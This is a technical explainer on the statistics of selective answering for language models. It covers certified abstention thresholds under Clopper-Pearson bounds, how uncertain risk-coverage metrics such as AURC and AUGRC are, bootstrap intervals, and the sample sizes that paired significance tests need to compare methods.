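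A system that makes mistakes can still show zero errors in a test. With a true selective risk of 5%, it will give 50 answers without an error about 8% of the time. When there are zero errors in *m* answers, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the selective risk is 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*), or roughly 3/*m*. This limit is 5.8% for 50 answers and 1% for 300.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

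A developer can use the same kind of upper limit to decide when a system should abstain. The aim is to find a threshold on the confidence score that keeps selective risk below a target, such as 5%. The developer also sets an error budget, written δ, which is the accepted chance that the procedure returns a threshold whose true risk is above the target. A δ of 5% corresponds to 95% confidence. The procedure has four steps:

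1. Collect calibration questions with known answers, separate from the data used to train the system or test the result.
2. Have the system answer all of them, and record each answer's confidence score and whether it is correct.
3. At each candidate threshold, count the answers that would be kept and the errors among them, and compute a one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the selective risk.
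4. Keep the most permissive threshold whose bound is no higher than the target. If none passes, the system has no certified threshold and declines everything.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this approach for neural networks that label images. They used a strict δ of 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they calibrated on about 5,000 images with a target error rate of 2%. At the chosen threshold, the network labeled 85% of the images in a separate test set and got 1.5% of those wrong. In all their experiments, the error rate on the test images stayed below the bound.

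The bound matters because a threshold can meet the target error rate on the calibration questions by luck. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used no bound. They chose the most permissive threshold whose observed error rate met the target. With entropy-based confidence scores for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the error rate on new questions was well above the strictest targets. This was only partly due to bad luck in calibration. The scores also failed to separate the model's confident mistakes from its correct answers, and when a threshold let no answers through, the researchers recorded the model's overall error rate.

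### How many answers a certificate needs

For a single threshold fixed in advance, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% takes at least 59 answers with no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.95^58 = 5.1% for 58 answers and 0.95^59 = 4.8% for 59. One error raises the requirement to 93 answers, and two errors raise it to 124.

Testing several thresholds requires more answers. If a total δ of 5% is divided equally among 20 candidate thresholds, each is tested at 0.25%. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) gives a formula for the smallest number of error-free answers that can certify a target error rate α with *G* thresholds: log(*G*/δ) divided by −log(1 − α), rounded up. With 20 thresholds and both α and δ at 5%, the minimum is 117.

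| Errors among the answers kept | Answers needed, one threshold | Answers needed, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 117 |
| 1 | 93 | 161 |
| 2 | 124 | 199 |

The figures 59 and 117 count answers above the threshold, not all calibration questions. If the threshold keeps half the answers, a developer needs about 118 labelled questions to get 59 answers above it, and about 234 to get 117.

Even a system that easily meets the target will often fail to get a certificate from a sample this small. A system with a true selective risk of 2.5%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of giving 59 answers without an error, and a 40% chance of giving 124 with two errors or fewer. A system that isn't certified may therefore not be good enough, or may only have been tested on too few questions.

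### Why the budget has to be shared

Choosing among thresholds after seeing the errors makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Suppose a confidence score is useless and the true risk is just over 5% at every threshold. A researcher sorts the answers from most to least confident and checks the bound after each additional answer, using the full δ of 5% every time. No threshold can pass before answer 59. The chance of at least one pass is 4.8% at that point, 7.5% by answer 93 and 9.3% by answer 124, and it keeps rising with further checks. Dividing δ among the thresholds fixes this, because the chance of a false pass at any of them is then at most δ.

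Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, which halves the range of candidate thresholds at each step. With 5,000 calibration images, the search takes 13 steps, and each step's bound gets a thirteenth of the total allowed chance of failure. Their proof treats the 13 thresholds as fixed in advance, but the search uses the labels to decide which threshold to test next. Adding up the bounds' chances of failure would require dividing the allowed total among all the thresholds the search could have reached.

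In CIC, a more recent framework for language models, the procedure departs further from the proof. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) prove that the guarantee holds for a preset list of *K* thresholds when each bound uses δ/*K*. Their implementation algorithm instead tries every confidence score in the calibration data as a threshold, each at the full δ, and keeps the most permissive one that passes.

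Dong and Shinnou justify using the full δ by appealing to fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in a preset order without splitting δ among them. That method is valid only if it stops at the first failure, but the CIC algorithm continues past failures. If the algorithm did stop, it would never certify a useful target, because its first test uses a single answer, and one correct answer can't show that the risk is below 5%. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the algorithm as written. They acknowledge that the guarantee is cleanest for a preset list of thresholds, and say that scanning every score requires a further data split or a correction.

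*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method of the same kind, also computes each bound at the full δ and keeps the most permissive threshold that passes. The problem can also arise without Clopper-Pearson bounds. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs an exact example in which a related scan, meant to control the average error rate, misses its target.

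Dong and Shinnou's experiments don't show whether their scan meets its guarantee, which limits how often the chosen threshold's error rate exceeds the target. They split each dataset in half 100 times, calibrated on one half and measured the error rate on the other. With Clopper-Pearson bounds and a target of 10%, the average error rate was between 7% and 9.2% for all seven models on both datasets, but an average below 10% doesn't show how many individual splits were above it.

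One valid way to avoid splitting δ across thresholds is to choose a single threshold on a development set and then certify it on separate calibration data at the full δ, as *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes. Because the calibration data are used to test only one threshold, 59 error-free answers are enough for the 5% target, but the development set needs its own labelled questions.

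Balaji makes fixed-sequence testing practical by setting the thresholds from training data and starting with one that should keep enough answers to pass. Balaji tested this on scores that predict whether a model has solved a school maths problem correctly, with targets set at three quarters of each model's overall error rate. Average coverage rose from 5% with a shared budget to 16% with this method. Both averages count calibration samples with no certificate as zero coverage.

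The budget has to cover everything the researcher searches over. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, compares 5 methods at 21 thresholds and 3 calibration sizes, and divides its 5% budget by all 315 combinations. For a 5% target, 315 tests would need 171 error-free answers, compared with 117 for 20 tests. The requirement grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of tests. Searches that a paper doesn't report are harder to correct for.

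### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions are drawn the same way as the questions the system will face later, and that the model, prompt and confidence score stay the same. A guarantee based on trivia questions therefore doesn't extend to medical ones. The guarantee also applies to the error rate over many questions, so it doesn't mean that any particular answer has at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

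A guarantee can hold even if most of the certificates issued are wrong. δ limits the chance of a false certificate over all possible calibration samples, including those in which no threshold passes. In one of Balaji's simulations, the procedure issued a certificate for only 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. The overall failure rate was therefore about 0.3%, far below the 10% that δ allowed. When a certificate was wrong, the true risk was typically only 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms. Balaji recommends reporting how often a procedure issues a certificate alongside its coverage.

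Dong and Shinnou's results include two cases that fit this pattern. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, with a 5% target, no threshold passed in 86 of the 100 splits, and the average error rate in the other 14 was 5.5%. For Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA, a threshold passed in only one split, with an error rate of 5.7%. Both error rates come from finite test sets, so the true error rates may have been within the target.

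A certificate also provides no evidence about abstention if the model would have met the target by answering every question. On TriviaQA, all seven of Dong and Shinnou's models had overall error rates below 17%. At targets of 20% and 25%, the calibrated systems answered every question. A random score could also have passed, so those results are no evidence that the method can separate right answers from wrong ones.

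A certificate also does not show that one method is better than another. Two methods can both pass at 5% when one has a true risk of 1% and the other 4%. One method can also fail where another passes because of a single unlucky error in calibration. Geifman and El-Yaniv certified two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, at the same 2% risk on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, counting a prediction as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. On the test images, coverage was 54% for VGG-16 and 59% for ResNet-50. The certificates are identical, so any evidence that ResNet-50 is better must come from the difference in coverage, which has its own sampling error.

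## How uncertain is a whole risk-coverage curve?

A certificate covers one threshold, but a selective answering system has an operating point for each distinct value of its confidence score. Papers often plot all of them as a risk-coverage curve, which shows selective risk at each level of coverage, and reduce the curve to one number such as AURC, the area under it. That number is also estimated from a sample of questions, and it can be less certain than the size of the test suggests because a few confident errors can account for much of it.

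### A curve from ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. We draw the curve by sorting the answers from most to least confident and lowering the threshold to include one more answer at a time. Selective risk at each step is the fraction of answers included so far that are wrong.

| Rank | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk | Weight of an error at this rank |
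|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 10% | 0 | 0% | 2.93 |
| 2 | correct | 20% | 0 | 0% | 1.93 |
| 3 | correct | 30% | 0 | 0% | 1.43 |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% | 1.10 |
| 5 | correct | 50% | 1 | 20% | 0.85 |
| 6 | correct | 60% | 1 | 17% | 0.65 |
| 7 | correct | 70% | 1 | 14% | 0.48 |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% | 0.34 |
| 9 | correct | 90% | 2 | 22% | 0.21 |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% | 0.10 |

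AURC is the average of the ten selective risks, which is 0.153 here. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses this definition for language models. For a random ranking, AURC would average 0.30, the overall error rate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes. Some papers, such as *Operadic consistency* (2026), instead report the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is one minus AURC.

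*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes AURC as the expected quality of a system whose target coverage is picked uniformly at random. So 1% coverage counts as much as 80% coverage, although few developers would deploy a chatbot that declines 99% of questions.

### AUROC and accuracy

AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, and it can be computed from the same table. The ten answers contain 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Three correct answers rank above the first error, six above the second and seven above the third, so 16 of the 21 pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 0.76. A random score has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has 1.

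These two values don't depend on the model's accuracy, but AURC depends on both accuracy and ranking. A model that gets 30% of a very large test wrong, with a confidence score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, has an AURC of 0.050. So does a model that gets 5% wrong and has a completely random confidence score.

A lower AURC is therefore not enough to show that a method is better at choosing what to decline.

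### Excess AURC and AUGRC

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, tried to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the best AURC that the same answers allow. A perfect score would put all the errors last, so selective risk would stay at zero until the correct answers ran out. For an error rate *r* on a large test, the area under that ideal curve is about

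*r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*)

In one of their examples, an image classifier got about 29% of 10,000 test images wrong, and about 6% of the half it was more confident about. The lowest possible AURC for that classifier was 0.048. For the ten answers above, the exact minimum is 0.065, which leaves an excess AURC of 0.088.

Geifman and colleagues intended excess AURC to make results on different problems comparable, but it does so only partly. A perfect confidence score always has an excess of zero, but the excess of a random one depends on the model's accuracy, and is about 0.25 at a 30% error rate and 0.05 at a 5% error rate. Excess AURC also can't change the ranking of two confidence scores for the same answers, because it subtracts the same amount from both.

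Another problem with AURC appears when the first and fourth answers in the table swap places, which makes the model's most confident answer wrong and changes nothing else.

| | Error at rank 4 | Error at rank 1 | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.153 | 0.337 | 0.300 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.088 | 0.272 | 0.235 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
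| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.095 | 0.125 | 0.150 |

After the swap, the confidence score has a worse AURC than a random ranking, although it still puts most correct answers above most wrong ones. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub et al., 2024) attributes such results to the excessive effect of confident errors on selective risk. It proposes AUGRC, the area under a curve of *generalized* risk, which is the number of wrong answers given divided by the total number of questions, answered or not. With ten questions, an error at rank 1 adds 10 percentage points to generalized risk at every coverage, whereas it makes selective risk 100% at the start of the curve.

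They also derive a formula for AUGRC from accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

For the original ten answers, this gives 0.050 + 0.045 = 0.095. In a benchmark of 13 confidence scores, Traub and colleagues found that switching to AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five of six datasets.

If two confidence scores rank the same answers, accuracy is the same for both, so the formula always gives the score with the higher AUROC the lower AUGRC. AUGRC adds information beyond AUROC only when the methods' answers also differ, and then a lower AUGRC may again come from better answers rather than better ranking.

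### Why confident errors dominate AURC

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show exactly how much each error counts. Over all the questions users might ask, AURC is the average of

−ln(1 − *G*) × loss

The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. *G* is the answer's confidence rank, the share of all answers with the same or lower confidence, so it is close to 1 for the most confident answers.

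The logarithm comes from adding up an error's effect over the whole curve. An error with rank *G* affects selective risk at every coverage from 1 − *G* to 1. At coverage *c*, the risk is an average over a share *c* of the questions, so the error counts 1/*c* times as much as it does at full coverage. Integrating 1/*c* from 1 − *G* to 1 gives −ln(1 − *G*).

In a finite test of *n* questions, the weight of an error at rank *k* from the top is 1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + ... + 1/*n*, a difference of two harmonic numbers. The last column of the first table lists these weights for ten answers. The three errors have weights of 1.10, 0.34 and 0.10, which add up to 1.53. Dividing this sum by ten gives the AURC of 0.153 again.

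The weights average 1 but are very uneven. On a large test, the most confident 5% of answers have 20% of the total weight, and the less confident half has 15%. AUGRC weights an error by *G* itself, which never exceeds 1.

In a test of 1,000 questions, an error in the top-ranked answer has a weight of 7.5 and adds 0.0075 to AURC, while an error in the middle of the ranking adds 0.0007. If a system's AURC is 0.05, one error at the top accounts for 15% of it.

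This also makes AURC noisy, because whether a sample of questions includes such an error depends largely on chance. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) add in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* that the order of the most confident answers usually means little. A model may give one answer a confidence of 99.8% and another 99.9% for no good reason, but AURC depends heavily on which of them is wrong.

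### Bias and convergence

Zhou and colleagues' 2025 paper also examines how well a finite test estimates the true AURC. The estimated weights are, on average, too high for less confident answers and too low for the most confident ones. With a good confidence score, most errors are among the less confident answers, so the measured AURC tends to be slightly too high. At a 30% error rate, for example, the best possible AURC is 0.065 with ten questions and 0.050 with unlimited questions, but with 1,000 questions it is within 0.0002 of the unlimited value. This bias is therefore minor for tests of ordinary size.

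Random error is a bigger problem, especially at the top of the ranking. With 1,000 questions, their formula gives a typical error in the weight of 0.03 for the middle-ranked answer and 1.3 for the most confident one.

They prove that the error in estimated AURC shrinks at a rate of √(ln(*n*)/*n*) or faster. The paper's abstract gives the rate as √(ln(*n*))/*n*, with *n* outside the square root, but the proposition and its proof both put *n* inside. The abstract's faster rate can't be right, because the proof also includes an ordinary sampling error that shrinks only as 1/√*n*. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 questions reduces the correct bound by about 45%, whereas the abstract's rate would imply a reduction of 73%.

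Their experiments also indicate that the estimates converge. They divided test sets of images and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 items and compared each batch's AURC with the full test set's. The average error fell steadily as the batches grew.

### Bootstrapping the curve

No simple formula like Wilson's gives an interval for AURC, since the selective risks along the curve share most of their answers. The usual solution is the bootstrap, which treats the test set as a stand-in for all possible questions and draws new test sets from it:

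1. For each question, keep the answer's confidence score and its grade together.
2. Draw *n* questions at random from the *n* in the test, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. If the questions come in groups, such as ten about each passage, draw whole groups.
3. Rank the drawn answers again by confidence, and recompute the curve, AURC and AUROC.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
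5. Sort the resulting AURC values and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of a 95% interval. Do the same for AUROC.

The re-ranking in step 3 is essential because keeping each answer's original weight would leave the uncertainty about its rank out of the interval.

The bootstrap shows how much a single confident error can affect AURC. In a test of 1,000 questions, a given question is missing from about 37% of the resamples, appears once in 37% and appears at least twice in 26%. If the most confident answer is wrong, it adds nothing to AURC when it is missing from the resample, 0.0075 when it appears once, and about 0.014 when it appears twice.

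But the bootstrap can't produce errors that the test did not contain. Suppose the true error rate among a system's most confident 5% of answers is 2%. In a test of 1,000 questions, there is a 36% chance that the 50 most confident answers include no errors. If that happens, the curve will start at zero in nearly every resample, and the interval will make the system's most confident answers look safer than they are.

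The procedure also reuses the same replies, grades and trained model every time. The interval understates the full uncertainty because it excludes the variation from generating new replies, grading them again or retraining the model.

### One coverage or the whole curve

A researcher can also use the resamples to compute an interval for selective risk at each coverage. Each of these pointwise intervals has a 95% chance of containing the true risk at its coverage. A pointwise interval is enough for researchers who chose one coverage, such as 80%, before seeing the results.

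A claim about the whole risk-coverage curve, or about a coverage the researcher picked because the curve looked good there, needs a simultaneous band, which is wide enough to contain the entire true curve, over a stated range, 95% of the time. Separate 95% intervals at each coverage are too narrow for this. If a paper showed such intervals at 20 coverages and they were independent, all 20 would contain their true values only 36% of the time. Neighbouring points share most of their answers, so the real figure is higher, but it is still below 95%.

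As with certificates, the simplest way to get a band is to divide the allowed 5% chance of error among the points. *SIFT* (2026), a method for checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, does this for selective risk. With 20 points, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.75%, which makes it about 1.5 times as wide as a 95% interval under the normal approximation.

The band can be narrower because neighbouring points on the curve tend to have similar errors. For each resample, the researcher finds the largest gap between the resampled curve and the original, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest gaps replaces the usual 1.96 at every point on the curve. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) uses a one-sided version of this method, with simulated fluctuations instead of resampled patients.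 Its bounds are often much tighter than those from dividing the 5% among the points.

Neither approach can reduce the uncertainty much at the left end of the curve, where coverage is low and the risk is calculated from very few answers. The table shows 95% Wilson intervals for a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions.

| Coverage | Answers given | Errors | Selective risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
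| 1% | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 5% | 50 | 1 | 2% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| 20% | 200 | 8 | 4% | 2.0% to 7.7% |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 10% | 7.7% to 12.9% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 22.4% to 27.8% |

The measured risk is lowest at 1% coverage, but the data there are compatible with a higher risk than at full coverage. AURC also puts the most weight on each answer at this low-coverage end of the curve.

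Statisticians often leave such regions out. The oncology study builds its band only where at least 15 patients are selected, and sets the upper bound on risk to 100% everywhere else. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) likewise restricts its bands to an interval that excludes both ends of the curve. A paper on abstention could start its curve at the lowest coverage anyone might use, such as 20%, and compute the area from there. The researcher should fix the starting point before looking at the results, because moving it can change which method looks better.

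### Tied scores and different conventions

The calculations so far assume that no two answers have the same confidence score, an assumption that *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* states explicitly. But language models often produce tied scores. A model asked for its confidence may output "95%" for hundreds of answers, and a score based on agreement among ten replies has at most ten values.

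Suppose the first five answers in the original example all have a confidence of 95%. No threshold can separate them, so their order in the ranking is arbitrary. If the software keeps them in file order, the one error among them could be anywhere from first, which gives an AURC of 0.337, to fifth, which gives 0.128. The average over all possible orders is 0.208. If the file lists correct answers before wrong ones, the method will look better than it is.

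Averaging over many random orders of the tied answers solves the problem. The average corresponds to a system that accepts answers whose score equals the threshold with a fixed probability, which Franc and colleagues show can be part of an optimal strategy. In AUROC, a tie between a correct and a wrong answer counts as half of a correctly ordered pair. With the five tied answers, AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.71.

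Papers also compute the area in different ways. Instead of averaging the selective risks, *Knowing When Not to Answer* joins the operating points with straight lines and measures the area under them. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) does the same from a coverage of 1/*n* to 1, then divides by the width of that range. For the ten answers with an error at rank 1, this gives 0.302, while averaging gives 0.337. The difference is small on large tests, but AURC values from two papers are only comparable if both state how they computed them.

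The Pap smear study also warns against pooling predictions from different data splits. It trained and tested its classifier on five splits and adjusted the confidence values separately for each. Ranking all the predictions together can give a noticeably different AURC from averaging the five separate ones, because the same confidence value can mean different things in different splits. The same problem can arise when a paper merges several question sets into a single curve.

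### How wide the intervals are in practice

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets. Each detector gives an answer a risk score, so low risk corresponds to high confidence. The paper reports bootstrap intervals for the AUROC of ten detectors on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The table shows three of these detectors. Perplexity is based on the probability of the answer's words, self-evaluation asks the model whether its answer is correct, and MIND is a probe of the model's internal activations.

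| Detector | TriviaQA (1,964 answers) | TruthfulQA (154 answers) | HumanEval (33 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 83.1% (81.3% to 84.9%) | 55.8% (46.4% to 64.4%) | 52.6% (29.6% to 77.4%) |
| Self-evaluation | 76.2% (74.1% to 78.2%) | 59.2% (50.3% to 68.0%) | 86.7% (72.6% to 97.0%) |
| MIND | 86.0% (84.6% to 87.6%) | 75.3% (67.5% to 82.3%) | 67.8% (44.8% to 86.5%) |

On TriviaQA, the intervals are 3 to 4 points wide, so all three detectors are clearly better than chance. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the intervals are 15 to 18 points wide, and perplexity may be no better than a random score. On HumanEval's programming tasks, five of the ten detectors have intervals that extend below 50%.

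AUROC compares correct answers with wrong ones, so the smaller group limits its precision, however many answers there are in total. The AUROC values for HumanEval imply that the 33 answers split into groups of 10 and 23. A test of 1,000 questions would also give an imprecise AUROC if the model made only 20 errors.

Li and colleagues resampled correct and wrong answers separately, which keeps accuracy the same in every resample. This is reasonable for AUROC, but it would generally make an AURC interval too narrow, because AURC also depends on accuracy. They note that their intervals don't include variation from new replies, new grading or retrained detectors.

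They also used the test set to decide which direction of each score means higher risk, and kept that direction fixed in all the resamples. Their main results contain no AUROC below 50%, which suggests that they reversed any score that would otherwise have fallen below it. A useless detector would then score above 50% on average. Its expected AUROC would be about 59% with 10 answers in one class (correct or wrong) and 23 in the other. If the classes are equally common, it would be about 54% for 154 answers and 51% for 1,964. The bootstrap intervals don't correct for this, because the direction is chosen before the resampling. Choosing it on the training data would avoid the problem.

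## How many questions does it take to show that one method beats another?

Researchers often put a 95% interval around each method's error rate and accept the difference as real only if the intervals don't overlap. This check misses many real differences. If both rates have a standard error of 1 point, the intervals stop overlapping only when the rates are 3.92 points apart. But if the rates are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 points, so a gap of 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 points is already significant at the 5% level. The p-value is the chance that two equally good methods would show a gap at least as large as the one observed. Requiring that the intervals not overlap here means requiring a p-value below 0.006 instead of 0.05.

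The check is even less suitable when both methods are tested on the same questions. A test that happens to contain many hard questions raises both error rates but affects the gap between them much less.

*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compared how well Gemini and Grok chose a medical specialty for the same 546 patient descriptions. Only Gemini was right on 17 of them and only Grok was right on 6, so Gemini's accuracy was 2 points higher. A test based on those 23 descriptions gives a p-value of 0.035. If each model had been tested on a separate set of 546 descriptions, with accuracy of about 80%, the same gap would have had a p-value of about 0.4. The study made four such comparisons, and correcting for that raised the p-value from 0.035 to 0.10.

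### The paired standard error

A paired comparison looks at the difference between the two methods on each question. Score a reply 1 if it is a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and let *d* be method A's score minus method B's on the same question. With *n* questions and an average difference *d̄*, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference as

SE = √( Σ(*d* − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) )

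If both methods are wrong on a question, or neither is, *d* is zero. So if only A is wrong on *x* questions and only B is wrong on *y*, the standard error is approximately

SE ≈ √(*x* + *y* − (*x* − *y*)²/*n*) / *n*

The less often the methods disagree, the more precisely the test measures the gap between them. Miller calls this gain "free" because it takes no extra questions. If the two methods' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, as doubling the number of questions would.

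The formula assumes independent questions. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, Miller's clustered version adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

SE = √( Σ over groups (Σ within group (*d* − *d̄*))² ) / *n*

If method A does better on all ten questions about one passage, those ten deviations add up instead of counting as ten separate pieces of evidence. In the extreme case where all ten always move together, the clustered standard error is √10, or about 3.2, times the ordinary one.

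Miller measured how correlation between questions about the same passage affects the scores of single models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. Pairing removes some of this correlation, but not the part that comes from passages that suit one method better than the other.

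### When two selectors share the same answers

Comparing two confidence scores is especially simple when both are used to select from the same model's answers. At matched coverage, only questions answered under one score and declined under the other can show a difference between them.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and selectors A and B each pass 700 of its answers to the user. They differ on 40 of the wrong answers, which one selector passes and the other withholds.

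| Wrong answers | Number |
|---|---|
| Passed by both selectors | 69 |
| Passed by A only | 15 |
| Passed by B only | 25 |

A has 84 errors in 700 answers, a selective risk of 12.0%, and B has 94, or 13.4%. The gap of 1.4 points comes entirely from the 40 errors that only one method lets through, because the 69 shared errors add the same amount to both rates. Correct answers don't need a separate count. Both methods answer the same number of questions, so A's ten fewer errors mean ten more correct answers.

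If the selectors were equally good, each of the 40 errors would be as likely to get past one as the other. The p-value is then the probability that 40 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 15, in either direction, which is about 0.15. This is a two-sided binomial test, also known as a sign test or an exact McNemar test. The result favours A, but chance could easily have produced it.

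The paired standard error gives a 95% interval for the gap of −0.3 to 3.2 points. Treating the two sets of 700 answers as independent samples would give −2.1 to 4.9, which is about twice as wide. Even with pairing, 40 disagreements are too few to establish a gap this small. They would have to split at least 27 to 13, a gap of 2 points, to bring the p-value below 0.05.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that the paired standard error, the bootstrap and the sign test give nearly the same answer in large samples. All three are then approximately equivalent to dividing *x* − *y* by √(*x* + *y*) and comparing the result with a bell curve, where *x* and *y* are the numbers of disagreements that favor each method. For 25 and 15, this approximation gives a p-value of 0.11, while the exact sign test gives 0.15, so the exact test is safer when disagreements are few. The software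 library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact test for fewer than 25 disagreements and a corrected approximation otherwise.

### When the answers differ too

An abstention-trained model and a selective answering system can give different answers to the same question. At matched coverage, the sign test still works if it counts every question on which exactly one method gives a wrong answer, whether the other answers correctly or declines. A significant result then shows that one method has a lower selective risk, though it may not be better at choosing which questions to answer.

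If coverage differs, the method with fewer wrong answers may still have the higher selective risk, so counting errors is no longer enough. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they compare two diagnostic tests. *testCompareR* defines a test's positive predictive value as the number of true positives divided by the number of all positive results. If we treat a passed answer as a positive result and a correct answer as a case of the disease, this value is the share of passed answers that are correct. *Compbdt*, another program for comparing diagnostic tests, includes Kosinski's statistical test for comparing two such values measured on the same patients.

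Kosinski's test is suitable for comparing two selectors that judge the same answers, but not two models that give different answers. When the answers are the same, each one is either right or wrong for both selectors, just as a patient either has the disease or doesn't, whichever diagnostic test is used.

The paired bootstrap can handle all these cases. The researcher resamples questions as for a risk-coverage curve, but keeps both methods' replies, grades and confidence scores together for each question. In each resample, the researcher counts the trained model's answers, resets the other system's threshold so that it answers the same number of questions, and computes the difference in risk. The middle 95% of these differences is the 95% confidence interval. Resampling the two methods separately would lose the benefit of pairing.

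*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) uses the method to compare two confidence scores for the same multiple-choice answers. One is the model's own judgement of whether its answer is correct, and the other comes from the average log-probability of the answer's words. Phalod drew 2,000 resamples for each of five small models on two datasets, with two wordings of the self-check prompt.

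| Model and dataset (default prompt) | AUROC gain from self-check | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.331 | 0.293 to 0.369 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.073 | 0.020 to 0.129 |
| Phi-2, TruthfulQA | 0.018 | −0.038 to 0.071 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | −0.199 | −0.273 to −0.128 |

Of the 20 intervals, eight are entirely above zero, five are entirely below zero and seven include zero. Phalod describes them as exploratory and didn't correct them for multiple comparisons, but the intervals in the first and last rows are too far from zero for a correction to matter.

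The self-check also has to beat a stronger baseline, the total log-probability of the answer, which needs no second query to the model. Phalod gives no intervals for the differences in this comparison. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, the self-check has an AURC of 0.143 and the total log-probability has 0.154, a gap small enough to need an interval. The gap also reflects answering ability as well as selection, because the total log-probability can favour a different answer.

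### Power and sample size

Power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. A result is significant at the 5% level when the measured difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. Since the standard error is σ/√*n*, the number of questions needed to detect a true difference δ is

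*n* = 2.80² × σ² / δ² = 7.85 × σ² / δ²

For a paired comparison of error rates, σ² is the share of questions on which exactly one method is wrong, minus δ². Suppose the first method is wrong on 20% of the questions, the second is wrong on 18%, and exactly one of them is wrong on 10%. Then the first method alone is wrong on 6% and the second alone on 4%. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0004) / 0.0004, or about 1,950 questions.

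With a separate set of questions for each method, σ² is the sum of the two variances, 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.308. This requires about 6,000 questions per method, or 12,000 in total. The table gives the requirements for other differences when the weaker method has an error rate of 20%.

| True difference | Paired, 10% discordant | Paired, 16% discordant | Unpaired, per method |
|---|---|---|---|
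| 1 point | 7,800 | 12,600 | 24,600 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,100 | 6,000 |
| 5 points | 310 | 490 | 900 |

The 16% column follows a rule of thumb from Wang, who compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the paired variance is close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is one model's accuracy, which gives 0.16 at 80% accuracy. Two versions of the same system usually disagree less than two unrelated models, and a small pilot test can estimate how much less.

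*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) finds a similar reduction on a public leaderboard. Across 40 pairs of models, an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired. Even with pairing, the test could not detect 11 of the 40 gaps between models with 80% power.

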